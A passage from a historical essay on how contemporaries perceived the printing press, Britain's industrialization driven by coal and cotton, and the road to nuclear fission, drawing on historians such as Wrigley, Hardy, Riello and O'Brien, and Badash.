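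Other historians also doubt that the press alone caused the cultural changes. Kostylo warns against exaggerating its impact in the early years, when it mainly multiplied texts that were already popular as manuscripts. She also argues that the idea of intellectual property came more from the growth of a market in books than from the press itself. Scribes continued to find work for decades. One of them, Zacharias Callierges, gave up copying to become a printer and returned to copying when his printing business failed.

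Eisenstein agreed that printing did not act alone. She pointed out that her title calls the press "an agent", not "the agent", and said she wanted to explain why many long-standing influences began to interact in new ways. People in East Asia had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg without anything like the Reformation, so the effects of a press must depend heavily on the society around it.

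The people who welcomed printing had a good excuse for failing to predict its effects. In 1460 the Reformation still depended on many things that had not happened, including the career of Martin Luther, who was not born until 1483. A very careful observer might have judged that cheap Bibles made a religious upheaval more likely, as Filippo more or less did, but could not have predicted the rest from the press alone.

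Printing may also have done less to spread industrial skills than one would expect, because craftsmen learned mostly from each other. For example, printers had been making books in Europe for about ninety years before the first known published instructions for casting type appeared, in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* (1540).

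## Who noticed Britain's industrialization, and who ruled it out

Many people wrote about Britain's factories and steam engines as they spread, but the historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls the change "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He writes that the man in the street in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through another one, which later generations would think more important.

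Wrigley also makes the stronger claim that the three great economists of the period, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, thought carefully about how far an economy could grow and concluded that growth must stop. They reasoned from a good theory to the wrong answer, whereas most people who failed to predict the effects of printing had probably not thought much about them.

### The argument from land

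Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Malthus his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798 and Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817. Their shared reasoning, as Wrigley sets it out, has these steps:

1. All production requires labour, capital and land. A growing country can add workers and tools, but its land is fixed.
2. Nearly everything people make depends on the land. Cloth needs pasture for sheep, and even iron needs woodland, because ironmasters burned charcoal to smelt it.
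3. Growth brings more people, who need more food, cloth and fuel.
4. Farmers must therefore cultivate worse land or work the existing land harder. Either way, each extra worker adds less than the one before.
5. Workers have to earn enough to live on, so profits fall.
6. Once profits are too low to reward investment, growth stops.

Economists call this end point the **stationary state**. To see how a country reaches it, suppose a farm worker must earn 10 sacks of grain a year to support a family. The country has land of four qualities, which farmers bring into use in turn as the population grows.

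| Worst land in use | Sacks grown per worker on that land | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Good | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Fair | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Poor | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In Ricardo's account, farmers on the better land still harvest more, but they compete to rent it, so the difference goes to the landlords. Profits everywhere fall to what a farmer can make on the worst land in use. When that profit reaches zero, nobody has a reason to hire another worker.

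Now suppose somebody invents a plough that raises every harvest by a fifth. The poor land yields 12 sacks and profit recovers to 2. Growth resumes, then stops again when farmers reach land so bad that it yields only 10 sacks even with the new plough. The country has more people, but its workers are no better off. One improvement only postpones the stationary state. To avoid it for good, improvements would have to keep coming faster than the land got worse, and the economists did not expect that.

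Smith thought Holland was approaching the end of this process, when a nation has acquired its "full complement of riches" and both wages and profits are low. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, explains that Smith used interest rates as a gauge, because lenders accept less when good investments are scarce. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime, but the Dutch government paid only 2%. Smith expected England to reach the same condition as Holland, but later.

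### How well the theory fitted the past

The Dutch economy had stopped growing. According to Wrigley, about 34% of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 people or more in 1700, but under 30% did by 1800. About 40% of England's male workers worked in farming in 1800, much the same as the Dutch share in the 1670s, so an observer could reasonably have taken the Netherlands as a guide to England's future.

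England's history also fitted the theory. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) compares wages with population over six centuries. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each worker had more land. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. The economists who held the theory did not have these figures, but they described the same pattern.

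The theory also affected how a believer would interpret new evidence. Wrigley points out that, on this view, faster growth would only end sooner and more abruptly. A sudden boom in cotton therefore did not count against the theory. A believer could admire the new mills and still expect the stationary state within a few generations.

### How coal broke the premise

The argument failed at its second step, because coal, which holds energy that plants stored over millions of years, freed industry from depending on what the land could grow in a year. Before coal, plants supplied nearly all of a country's food, fodder and fuel. They capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. Wrigley reports an estimate that plants in the United Kingdom could capture at most the energy in about 40 million tons of coal each year, and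 that people could not use much of that energy.

By the early nineteenth century Britain was mining more than 20 million tons of coal a year. The historian Rolf Peter Sieferle, whom Wrigley cites, estimated that each ton burned in a year saved a hectare of woodland. At that rate, British coal provided as much energy as 20 million hectares of woodland, nearly the area of Great Britain.

The change had begun long before. These shares, calculated here from VoxEU's figures for England and Wales, show how much of all the energy people used came from coal:

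| Decade | Coal's share of energy |
|---|---|
| 1560s | 11% |
| 1700s | 50% |
| 1750s | 61% |
| 1800s | 79% |
| 1850s | 92% |

The premise was therefore already partly false when Smith published in 1776. Coal was well known by then. By the end of the seventeenth century, roughly half the tonnage of the merchant fleet was carrying it down the east coast. But people had long used it only for heat, first in homes and salt works and later in brewing, glassmaking and, after decades of failed trials, ironmaking. Mechanical power still came mostly from people and animals, and the land had to feed them. Only an efficient steam engine could turn coal into motion as well.

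Nobody in Smith's day could have drawn up that table either, because it adds the heat of a coal fire to the work of a horse, and scientists did not establish a common measure for heat and work until the 1840s. People lacked a concept they needed, as with Darwin's glacier, but the gap was less complete because anyone could see that a town burning coal needed less wood.

John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the mid-nineteenth century, still made the old argument. He wrote that the materials of manufacture were "all drawn from the land" and that diminishing returns must eventually apply to them. Mill also expressed more hopeful views, according to Wrigley. He was right about cotton, which is a crop, but by then coal supplied nine tenths of Britain's energy.

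### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo had noticed machines, and in the third edition of his *Principles* (1821) he added a chapter withdrawing his earlier opinion that machinery benefits every class.

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 goes on wages each year. For one year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. He ends the year as rich as before, but £7,500 of his capital is now the machine and only £5,500 is left for wages, so he must dismiss more than half his workers. Ricardo concluded that the labourers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". But he did not want governments to discourage machines, and he thought the savings from them could create new jobs later.

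This chapter shows that Ricardo noticed the new machinery and took its effect on workers seriously enough to reverse himself in print. But he was asking how machines affect the division of income between classes, and he kept his argument about land and falling profits in the same book. He did not suggest that machines might let output per person rise indefinitely.

### How little the average showed

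Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England, or how much the economy produced from given amounts of land, labour and capital, did not grow between 1250 and 1590. It then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

Their method starts from the economists' own idea that more workers on the same land earn less each. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

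W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much output depends on land. One way to estimate α is to use the Black Death of 1348, which suddenly reduced L. The rise in wages that followed shows how much land per worker mattered. With α known, wages and population give an estimate of productivity for each decade.

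The formula also shows how productivity can grow without raising wages. If α is one half, the crowding from a 21% rise in the number of workers exactly cancels the gain from a 10% rise in productivity, and the wage stays the same. Something like this happened in England. In the early nineteenth century the population was on course to double in little more than 40 years, and Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth for the stagnation of real wages in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. A labourer who judged the state of the country by what his pay could buy would have seen little sign that it was industrializing.

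The researchers let the importance of land change after 1760. Landlords' rents rose only modestly while the numbers of workers and machines rose enormously, which implies that land mattered less over time. They attribute much of the faster growth in output to this change. If they hold land's importance constant, they get a much larger jump in productivity around 1810. Their results support Wrigley, since the condition that changed most was the one the classical economists had assumed was fixed.

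Older estimates had made the change look more dramatic. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 figures implied that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts's 1985 figures, as Wrigley converts them, reduce this to 29%. Crafts estimated that output per head grew by only 0.01% a year from 1760 to 1780, when Smith was writing his book. If that is right, the national average rose too little for Smith to notice.

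Cotton and the towns it built were very different. Censuses counted about 75,000 people in Manchester in 1801 and about 300,000 in 1851, and British mills used more than ten times as much raw cotton in 1850 as in 1800. The following figures, calculated here, convert each rate into the change over a working life of 40 years:

| Change | Over 40 years |
|---|---|
| Productivity, at the rate of 1600–1800 | Up 8% |
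| Output per head, at Crafts's rate for 1760–1831 | Up 15% |
| Productivity, at the rate of 1810–1860 | Up 22% |
| Coal use, at the rate of the 1800s to the 1850s | Threefold |
| Population of Manchester, at the rate of 1801–1851 | Threefold |
| Raw cotton used, at the rate of 1800–1850 | More than sixfold |

The first of these figures reflects a rise of 0.2% a year, which one bad harvest could hide. Educated people disagreed about far simpler facts. *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (Riello and O'Brien, 2004) reports that before the first census, in 1801, a significant minority of them believed that the population was stagnant or even shrinking. But anyone who had lived in Manchester for 40 years must have noticed that it had changed.

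### Growth before the cotton mills

Several eighteenth-century writers had noticed a slower change. *The making of Industrial Britain* (Hardy, 2016) quotes the London merchant Joshua Gee, who wrote in 1729 that little had changed between William the Conqueror and Elizabeth I, but that the nation's success in manufactures had begun under Elizabeth. In 1764 Adam Anderson wrote in *The Origin of Commerce* that trade, wealth and population had been growing since 1688. He added that the advance had "not been sudden, but gradual", and took this as a sign that it was solid.

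Smith agreed, writing that commerce and manufactures had been "continually advancing" since the beginning of Elizabeth's reign (1558–1603), with farming following slowly behind. Modern research seems to support his dating. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to 1600, and Hardy cites an estimate that nearly 38% of English workers were already in manufacturing, building and similar trades by about 1710.

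So Smith had noticed the growth and dated it well. His only mistake was to think it could not last, and the Dutch example supported that view.

The longer view survived in some trades after most people had turned their attention to cotton. In the East Midlands, where villagers knitted stockings on frames, local historians writing in 1815 and 1831 made a hero of William Lee, who had invented the frame in 1589.

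### Witnesses from 1789 to 1845

Public discussion of a sudden change began with cotton in the 1780s. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) traces it through a series of dated statements. In 1789 the journalist William Combe added a passage to Anderson's old book, saying that an event some years earlier had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". The event was the arrival of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, with which one water wheel could drive more than 4,000 threads at once. By "portended", Combe meant that most of the change was still to come. But he expected a revolution in manufactures, which is much less than a new course for human life.

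Others noticed the factories because of how they affected the people working in them. The Manchester doctor Thomas Percival pressed for reforms in 1796, and Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802. Like the early orders to censor the press, the act is good evidence that the authorities took something new seriously, but it does not show how important they thought it would become.

In 1812 the poet Robert Southey went much further. He wrote in the *Quarterly Review* that the lower orders had changed very little between the Reformation and about 1770, but that in the last forty years "a tremendous change has been going on". He named the improvement of machinery as a chief cause of this "moral revolution", and said that the manufacturing system had reached an extent unknown in any earlier age or country. He was clearly ranking the change against earlier history, even though he thought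 it had made life worse for most people.

Patrick Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton trade since the 1780s, wrote in 1814 that the progress of manufactures over thirty years "exceeds all credibility". He credited steam engines and, above all, machines for wool and cotton. The same year, in his long poem *The Excursion*, William Wordsworth mourned the harm to nature on "the darker side / Of this great change", a passage quoted in AIER's *The Great Enrichment Was Enriching from the Start*. These lines suggest that Wordsworth, at least, does not belong on Riello and O'Brien's list of famous writers who seemed unaware that they were living in an age of transition.

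Until the 1820s people had a sensible reason to doubt that the boom would last. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and Hardy reports fears that the war had artificially produced its success in manufacturing. The slumps after the war seemed to confirm these fears. Then the economy recovered, and politicians began to speak of a permanent change. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament in 1822 that a man who had been away since before 1792 would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". In 1824 William Huskisson, who was in charge of trade policy, said of the growth of cotton exports that he knew of nothing in the history of commerce "that can at all compare with this".

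Both men supported a campaign that year to put a statue of James Watt, who had improved the steam engine, in Westminster Abbey. No inventor had received such an honour before. Huskisson also used cotton to argue for free trade, presenting it as an industry that had succeeded without protection.

By the 1830s the idea that industry had undergone a revolution was commonplace. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, quotes Edward Baines, who wrote in his 1835 history of cotton that the new machines had caused "as great a revolution in manufactures as the invention of printing effected in literature". Peter Gaskell, who hated the factories, wrote in 1833 that steam-powered machinery had produced one of the most striking revolutions ever seen in the condition of half a great nation.

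Friedrich Engels, a young German whose family partly owned a Manchester cotton firm, gathered this testimony in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). He thought the industrial revolution had been as important for England as the political revolution had been for France. Engels ranked the change as highly as modern historians do, but he expected it to lead to a workers' revolution in England, which never came.

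### How the revolution got its name

In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of a later book, Wrigley says it was not evident to people at the time that their society was changing fundamentally. He offers the late spread of the term "industrial revolution" as indirect evidence.

People outside Britain used the term first. Riello and O'Brien list a French diplomat, Louis-Guillaume Otto, in 1799, followed by French and Belgian writers from 1819 onwards. Coleman found it in France in the 1820s and 1830s, mostly as a figure of speech. One writer, for example, applied it to new machines in the textile town of Rouen. In 1837 the French economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England, and two years later the Belgian Natalis Briavoinne used the term as a chapter title. Engels could therefore call it well known in 1845, but he was writing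 in German, and no English edition of his book appeared until 1887. (Riello and O'Brien also list the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848. Coleman notes that Marx and Engels used the term in a draft but not in the final text.)

Hardly anyone in Britain adopted the term "industrial revolution" at first. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that opening a country to foreign trade could cause "a complete industrial revolution", but he later weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". William Stanley Jevons used the term once in *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about the danger of running short of cheap coal. It became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject at Oxford in 1881 and 1882. His lectures appeared in 1884, after his death.

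Coleman gives two reasons why the British avoided the term "industrial revolution", and neither implies that they had overlooked the change. "Revolution" reminded them of the violence in France, which they regarded as something that happened to foreigners. "Industry" still usually meant hard work, so the phrase would have sounded odd. They wrote about "manufactures" and "the manufacturing system" instead. But Combe, Southey, Baines and Gaskell all called the change a "revolution", and Gaskell described nearly everything that Toynbee later did.

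The lack of a name is therefore weak evidence that people lacked the idea, though it is better evidence of when the idea became part of ordinary history. French writers had a special reason to want the term, because their own revolution had failed politically and many of them believed that Britain's modern economy had defeated Napoleon, a belief Riello and O'Brien consider mistaken.

### What visitors saw

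Riello and O'Brien examined about 90 diaries and travel books by visitors to Britain from mainland Europe and the United States, and drew on about 70 of them. They concentrated on the years between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and the Great Exhibition of 1851. They admit that the sample isn't representative, but it gives a good idea of how Britain struck foreigners.

The new industries amazed most visitors. Alexis de Tocqueville described thirty or forty factories rising above Manchester, each six storeys high. Hans Caspar Escher, a Swiss manufacturer who came in 1814, compared the chimneys to Egyptian obelisks. The French socialist Flora Tristan called a 500-horsepower steam engine a monster that filled the soul with terror. Most also thought the towns hideous. The architect Karl Friedrich Schinkel, who had come from Prussia to study iron and buildings, found nothing in an English industrial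 town pleasant to look at.

Foreign visitors had two advantages over residents. They could compare Britain with home, and many of them toured mines, ports and factories in several regions within a few weeks. Between them, they recorded that coal and steam were replacing wind, water and muscle, that iron was replacing wood, and that work was moving into very large buildings. They also asked whether their own countries should follow, and so treated industrialization as something that could happen anywhere. British critics more often focused on particular evils, such as child labour or bad housing.

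The travellers' accounts have weaknesses as evidence. They record what was unusual, so they make Britain look more industrial than it was. Few remarked on older ways of working, as the German writer Johann Georg Kohl did in Leeds in the early 1840s, when he marvelled that small clothmakers working at home had not yet vanished. Travellers also borrowed from each other, and several described the industrial districts as the realm of Vulcan, the Roman god of fire. The economist Michel Chevalier complained that visitors gaped at ships and chimneys without asking what had caused the wealth.

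Visitors foresaw the course of industrialization no better than residents did. The French engineer Charles Dupin thought France could industrialize more quickly, and almost no visitor from western Europe expected catching up to be very hard. Most hoped to get the machines without the slums, and many Americans thought the misery of Manchester was peculiar to Britain. Giacomo Beltrami, an Italian, warned that industry waxes and wanes like the moon, while farming is permanent. Many others thought English prosperity rested on false foundations. In 1850 the French radical Alexandre Ledru-Rollin published a book on the decline of England, just as a boom of some 25 years was beginning. Tocqueville and several others correctly predicted that England would avoid a revolution, but because of its aristocracy and national character, not because they expected workers to grow richer.

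### What the two sides disagree about

Riello and O'Brien conclude that before the middle of the nineteenth century even educated Britons could see only parts of industrialization. They write that it would stretch the sources to the limits of credibility to say that very many people in the decades after 1815 understood that they were living through a revolution of international importance for civilization. Hardy's witnesses made more modest claims, so they do not contradict this conclusion. Huskisson said that nothing in the history of commerce compared with the growth of cotton, but he did not say that it would change how people lived in every country.

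Most of the disagreement is therefore about the level of recognition. Combe and Percival noticed the change. Southey, Colquhoun, Liverpool, Huskisson, Baines and Gaskell ranked its importance very highly, at least for Britain. Hardly any of them foresaw its most important result, that output per person would keep rising for generations. Wrigley's account of Smith, Malthus and Ricardo is about foresight, and on that he is right. But "imperceptible" is too strong, because a prime minister described the change to Parliament.

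It is also unclear how many people shared these opinions. Hardy quotes ministers, a poet and writers on trade, but nobody surveyed ordinary people. Private diaries are a fairer sample than books about cotton, because people did not keep them to discuss industry. Riello and O'Brien report that only a few diaries from the period seem at all concerned with industrialization, which supports Wrigley's guess about ordinary opinion.

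Where people lived explains much of the difference. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Wrigley cites, imagined an economy in which a modern sector starts at 10% of the total and grows by 4% a year, while the rest grows by 1%. After 40 years the modern sector is nearly five times its original size, and the traditional one is about 50% larger. The two take 74 years to become equal. People in the modern sector would see a transformation, while people in the traditional one would see slow improvement at best. In Britain these two groups often lived in different counties. Much of the south of England, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland kept its old landscape, and the aristocracy and most famous writers lived in the country, with seasons in London and Bath. England had only 15 towns of more than 20,000 people in 1801. By 1851 it had 63, and the change had become hard to miss.

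People's occupations also affected what they noticed. Politicians read the official figures for imports and exports, in which cotton stood out. Hardy warns that this made the change look more sudden and more national than it was, because people said "Great Britain" when their evidence came mostly from Lancashire. Economists mainly studied how income is divided and how markets work, and they wrote little about machines.

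The date of a statement matters most in judging the economists. Smith published when Arkwright's first water-powered mill was about five years old, and he had no evidence of a break with the past. Malthus wrote in 1798, during a war and before any census. Ricardo has the weakest excuse, since his book came out in 1817, three years after Colquhoun's, and he lived to hear Liverpool's speech. But Britain was in one of its post-war slumps when he published, and a cautious observer could still have thought the boom was over.

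### Historians who doubt a sudden revolution

Contemporaries can hardly be blamed for missing a sudden change if there wasn't one. Michael Fores argued in 1981 that the British Industrial Revolution was a myth, and Crafts used his figures to persuade many others that growth before 1830 was slow. On this view, Gee, Anderson and Smith described the economy well, and Huskisson's generation exaggerated by treating cotton as if it were the whole economy.

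Coleman objected that historians who rely on growth rates almost totally ignore what people at the time said they were experiencing. He thought the witnesses missed some things too, and he called the stories of catastrophe and of heroic enterprise half-truths. But the growth rates and the testimony can both be right, because an average can rise slowly while particular places change beyond recognition, as Mokyr's example shows.

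A slow change can also be a turning point, as the shift to farming was. Wrigley accepts the estimates of slower growth and argues that the revolution was less that growth sped up than that it lasted. Population was growing at a rate almost unprecedented in Europe, and earlier experience suggested that output per head should have fallen sharply, but it rose a little.

That kind of turning point is very hard to see while living through it, because no single year can show that a slowdown has failed to arrive. Even after thirty years of growth, it might still be on its way. The people best equipped to notice were those who believed the theory, because only they had a clear idea of what should have gone wrong. The censuses of 1801, 1811 and 1821 gave them the population figures. But many in government took those figures as a warning about the cost of supporting the poor, and most of the elite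 put more hope in sending people to the colonies than in machines. According to VoxEU, Karl Marx's generation was the first to see output rising rapidly and think it reasonable to expect more.

At least one person had said so earlier. In January 1830 the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book in which Southey attacked the manufacturing system. He imagined prophesying that in 1930 fifty million people would live in Britain and Ireland, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own time. Every house would have machines built on principles not yet discovered, and railways would replace every highway. He expected little agreement, writing that if he made such a prophecy, "many people would think us insane". Readers remember the passage because so much of it came true, including the population, which was about 49 million by 1930.

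## The nuclear age before and after Hiroshima

Most people learned that nuclear weapons existed on a single day, whereas the British had decades to get used to steam engines and cotton mills. On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb, and President Truman announced it sixteen hours later. Commentators soon called the bombing the start of a new age. Before the war, scientists had argued for nearly forty years about whether anyone could release the energy in atoms, and some of the best informed thought it very unlikely.

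### Forty years of speculation

Soon after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, physicists realized that radioactive atoms give off far more energy than any chemical reaction. But the atoms give it off slowly, and nobody could speed them up. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) collects what people said about this energy between 1900 and 1939. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", perhaps only awaiting a suitable detonator. During the First World War he estimated that a pound of matter could match 150 tons of dynamite if somebody found a way to release its energy at once, and he urged people to learn to live without war before anyone did.

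H. G. Wells used Soddy's ideas in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities in a war set in 1956 and the survivors set up a world government. This was impressive foresight, but Wells published a great many predictions, and some were wrong, such as his expectation that the First World War would end war. He also had no idea how an atomic bomb might work, and the ones in his novel go on exploding for weeks.

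The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that humanity was approaching a revolution greater than any before it, because people would inevitably take control of atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century. He asked whether they would know how to use it without destroying themselves.

There were also many false alarms in the same decades. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and in 1903 newspapers reported that an ounce of it could drive a car around the earth. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms by firing protons at them in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge. A British newspaper announced on its front page that the limitless energy released "may transform civilisation", according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. But the experiment used far more energy than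 it released.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, rejected such hopes at a meeting of the British Association on 11 September 1933. People often quote him as a great expert who was spectacularly wrong, but how wrong he was depends on which report of the speech they use:

- In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he said that anyone who claimed to be able to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.
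- The London *Times* of 12 September, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he applied the word to anyone who looked for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms".
- A short cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

The first version was correct about the methods of 1933. Only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, releasing some 17 million electron volts, but accelerating each proton took up to a million electron volts, whether or not it hit. At that rate Rutherford's team put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. The other two versions omit the qualification about current methods, so they read as a forecast, which proved wrong.

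Rutherford probably also held the more pessimistic view. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography quotes him as saying that nobody was ever likely to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. Yet in January 1936 Rutherford told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them with little energy.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect to delay it. In about 1930 Rutherford did tell Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But Jenkin's theory seems doubtful, because Rutherford pointed a public audience towards neutrons, which he would hardly have done if he were trying to hide the prospect.

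Other leading physicists were just as sceptical. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein had called efforts to release atomic energy fruitless. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to become more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. A few disagreed, such as Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture.

Badash and colleagues explain that both sceptics and optimists were thinking about how to improve known processes, all of which chipped small pieces off atoms. Nobody expected an atom to break in two. Like Ricardo on land, the sceptics reasoned well from a false premise. The optimists had no better premise, but they were more confident that somebody would find a way.

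### Szilard's chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard came closest to foreseeing how atomic energy would be released. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled reading about Rutherford's speech and then stopping at a red light on Southampton Row in London. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that some element might give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Each of those could make another atom do the same, and a large enough mass would sustain a chain reaction.

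Szilard's words come from tapes that his wife made late in his life and his editors published after his death, not from a record dated at the time. He told the story twice with slightly different details, as BBC's *A Point of View* notes, and historians disagree about when it happened. He also misremembered when artificial radioactivity was discovered. He credited Wells with correctly placing the discovery in 1933, but the Joliot-Curies made it in 1934.

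Szilard's patent applications, which he began filing on 12 March 1934, are much better evidence. He assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and the government did not publish it until 1949. The historian Alex Wellerstein concluded on his blog, Restricted Data, that it describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. In Szilard's main example, a carbon atom absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, which a beryllium atom absorbs, releasing another double neutron. Each reaction causes only one more, so the process never grows. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons, but Wellerstein calculates that this would absorb energy instead of producing it.

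Szilard had the right general idea but no element that would make it work. In a passage he removed from the final version, he named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up, though Wellerstein doubts that he meant splitting. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to dismiss the scheme as too speculative. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so the idea was respectable physics at the time. That is a fair defence of Szilard's competence, but he still lacked an element that would work.

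On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons.

### The discovery of fission

Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a neutron had made the uranium nucleus stretch and break in two, like a drop of liquid, releasing about 200 million electron volts. The most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts per atom. Frisch called the process fission. When he described it to Bohr in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

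Physicists had evidence of nuclear fission before they had the concept, as Darwin did when he overlooked the traces of a glacier in Wales. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. Once physicists had the concept, they saw its importance within days. On 25 January 1939, when John Dunning and his colleagues at Columbia University confirmed fission, Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The same day, according to OSTI, a US government office for scientific information, Szilard wrote to the banker Lewis Strauss that the discovery might lead to energy on a large scale and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". The next day he cabled London to keep his patent alive.

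Physicists next asked whether a splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. By April, teams in Paris and New York had estimated that each fission releases between 2 and 3.5 neutrons. If two of them go on to split further atoms, the number of fissions doubles at every step. Each step takes a tiny fraction of a second, and after about 80 doublings, a single step would split as many atoms as a pound of uranium contains.

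Writers often report that Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. The story comes from Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility secret, and Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

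The exchange is plausible but, again, Szilard described it some twenty years later, in a story in which he was the far-sighted one. If Fermi did say 10%, he was not being foolish, since nobody had yet detected the neutrons. He and Szilard seem to have disagreed less about the odds than about how to respond to a small chance of disaster.

### What newspaper readers could have known in 1939

The press covered fission from the start. On 28 January 1939, the *Evening Star* in Washington reported the most powerful atomic blast yet achieved, but added that it currently had no significance as a power source. On 11 February, *Science News Letter* apparently became the first publication to connect fission with explosives when it told readers to disregard predictions that the experiments would blow up the world. At a meeting of physicists in April, Bohr said that an explosion in pure uranium-235, a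 rare form of the element, could destroy a laboratory and its surroundings for many miles. The comedian Fred Allen joked about atom smashing.

Some of the coverage was wildly exaggerated. William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote in May that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. The bomb that hit Hiroshima destroyed about five square miles.

The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made a better judgment of the atomic bomb just before the war. He wrote that people had consistently exaggerated the power of scientific weapons, but that "it would be difficult to exaggerate this". He expected people to misuse the bomb, but thought the Americans must build it before the Germans did. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that nuclear weapons were conceivable.

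Physicists said surprisingly little about what nuclear weapons would do to international relations or to their own profession. Many thought nobody could build a bomb during the coming war, and perhaps not ever. Bohr argued in April 1939 that it would take the entire efforts of a country, because uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate. He wrongly concluded that nobody would do it, but he had a good idea of the scale, as the United States eventually spent two billion dollars.

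### Forecasts by insiders

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Einstein to warn the American government. The *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR*, which Szilard drafted, is dated 2 August. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction seemed almost certain in the immediate future, while a bomb was "conceivable – though much less certain". He thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft but could reach a port by ship. He asked only for an official contact, a secure supply of uranium and help raising money. Roosevelt heard about the letter on 11 October and set up a committee, and the military provided $6,000 early in 1940.

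Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in England, were much more confident. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940, they told the British government that a bomb needed only about a pound of uranium-235 and would be "practically irresistible". They foresaw that wind would spread its radioactivity and that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They also described nuclear deterrence, five years before anyone had a nuclear weapon, arguing that since no shelter would work on a large scale, the best reply to a German bomb was a counter-threat with a similar one.

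By the last year of the war, people inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, were trying to predict what would follow. In a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, Bohr wrote that the weapon would completely change the conditions of warfare and that, without an agreement to control it, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He published parts of the memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). The date is firm, but Bohr chose the passages six years later, so they may make him look more perceptive than the whole memorandum would.

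On 25 April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave the new president, Truman, his *Memorandum discussed with the President*. Stimson described a weapon more terrible than any in history and wrote that the United States would almost certainly not remain the only country able to make it.

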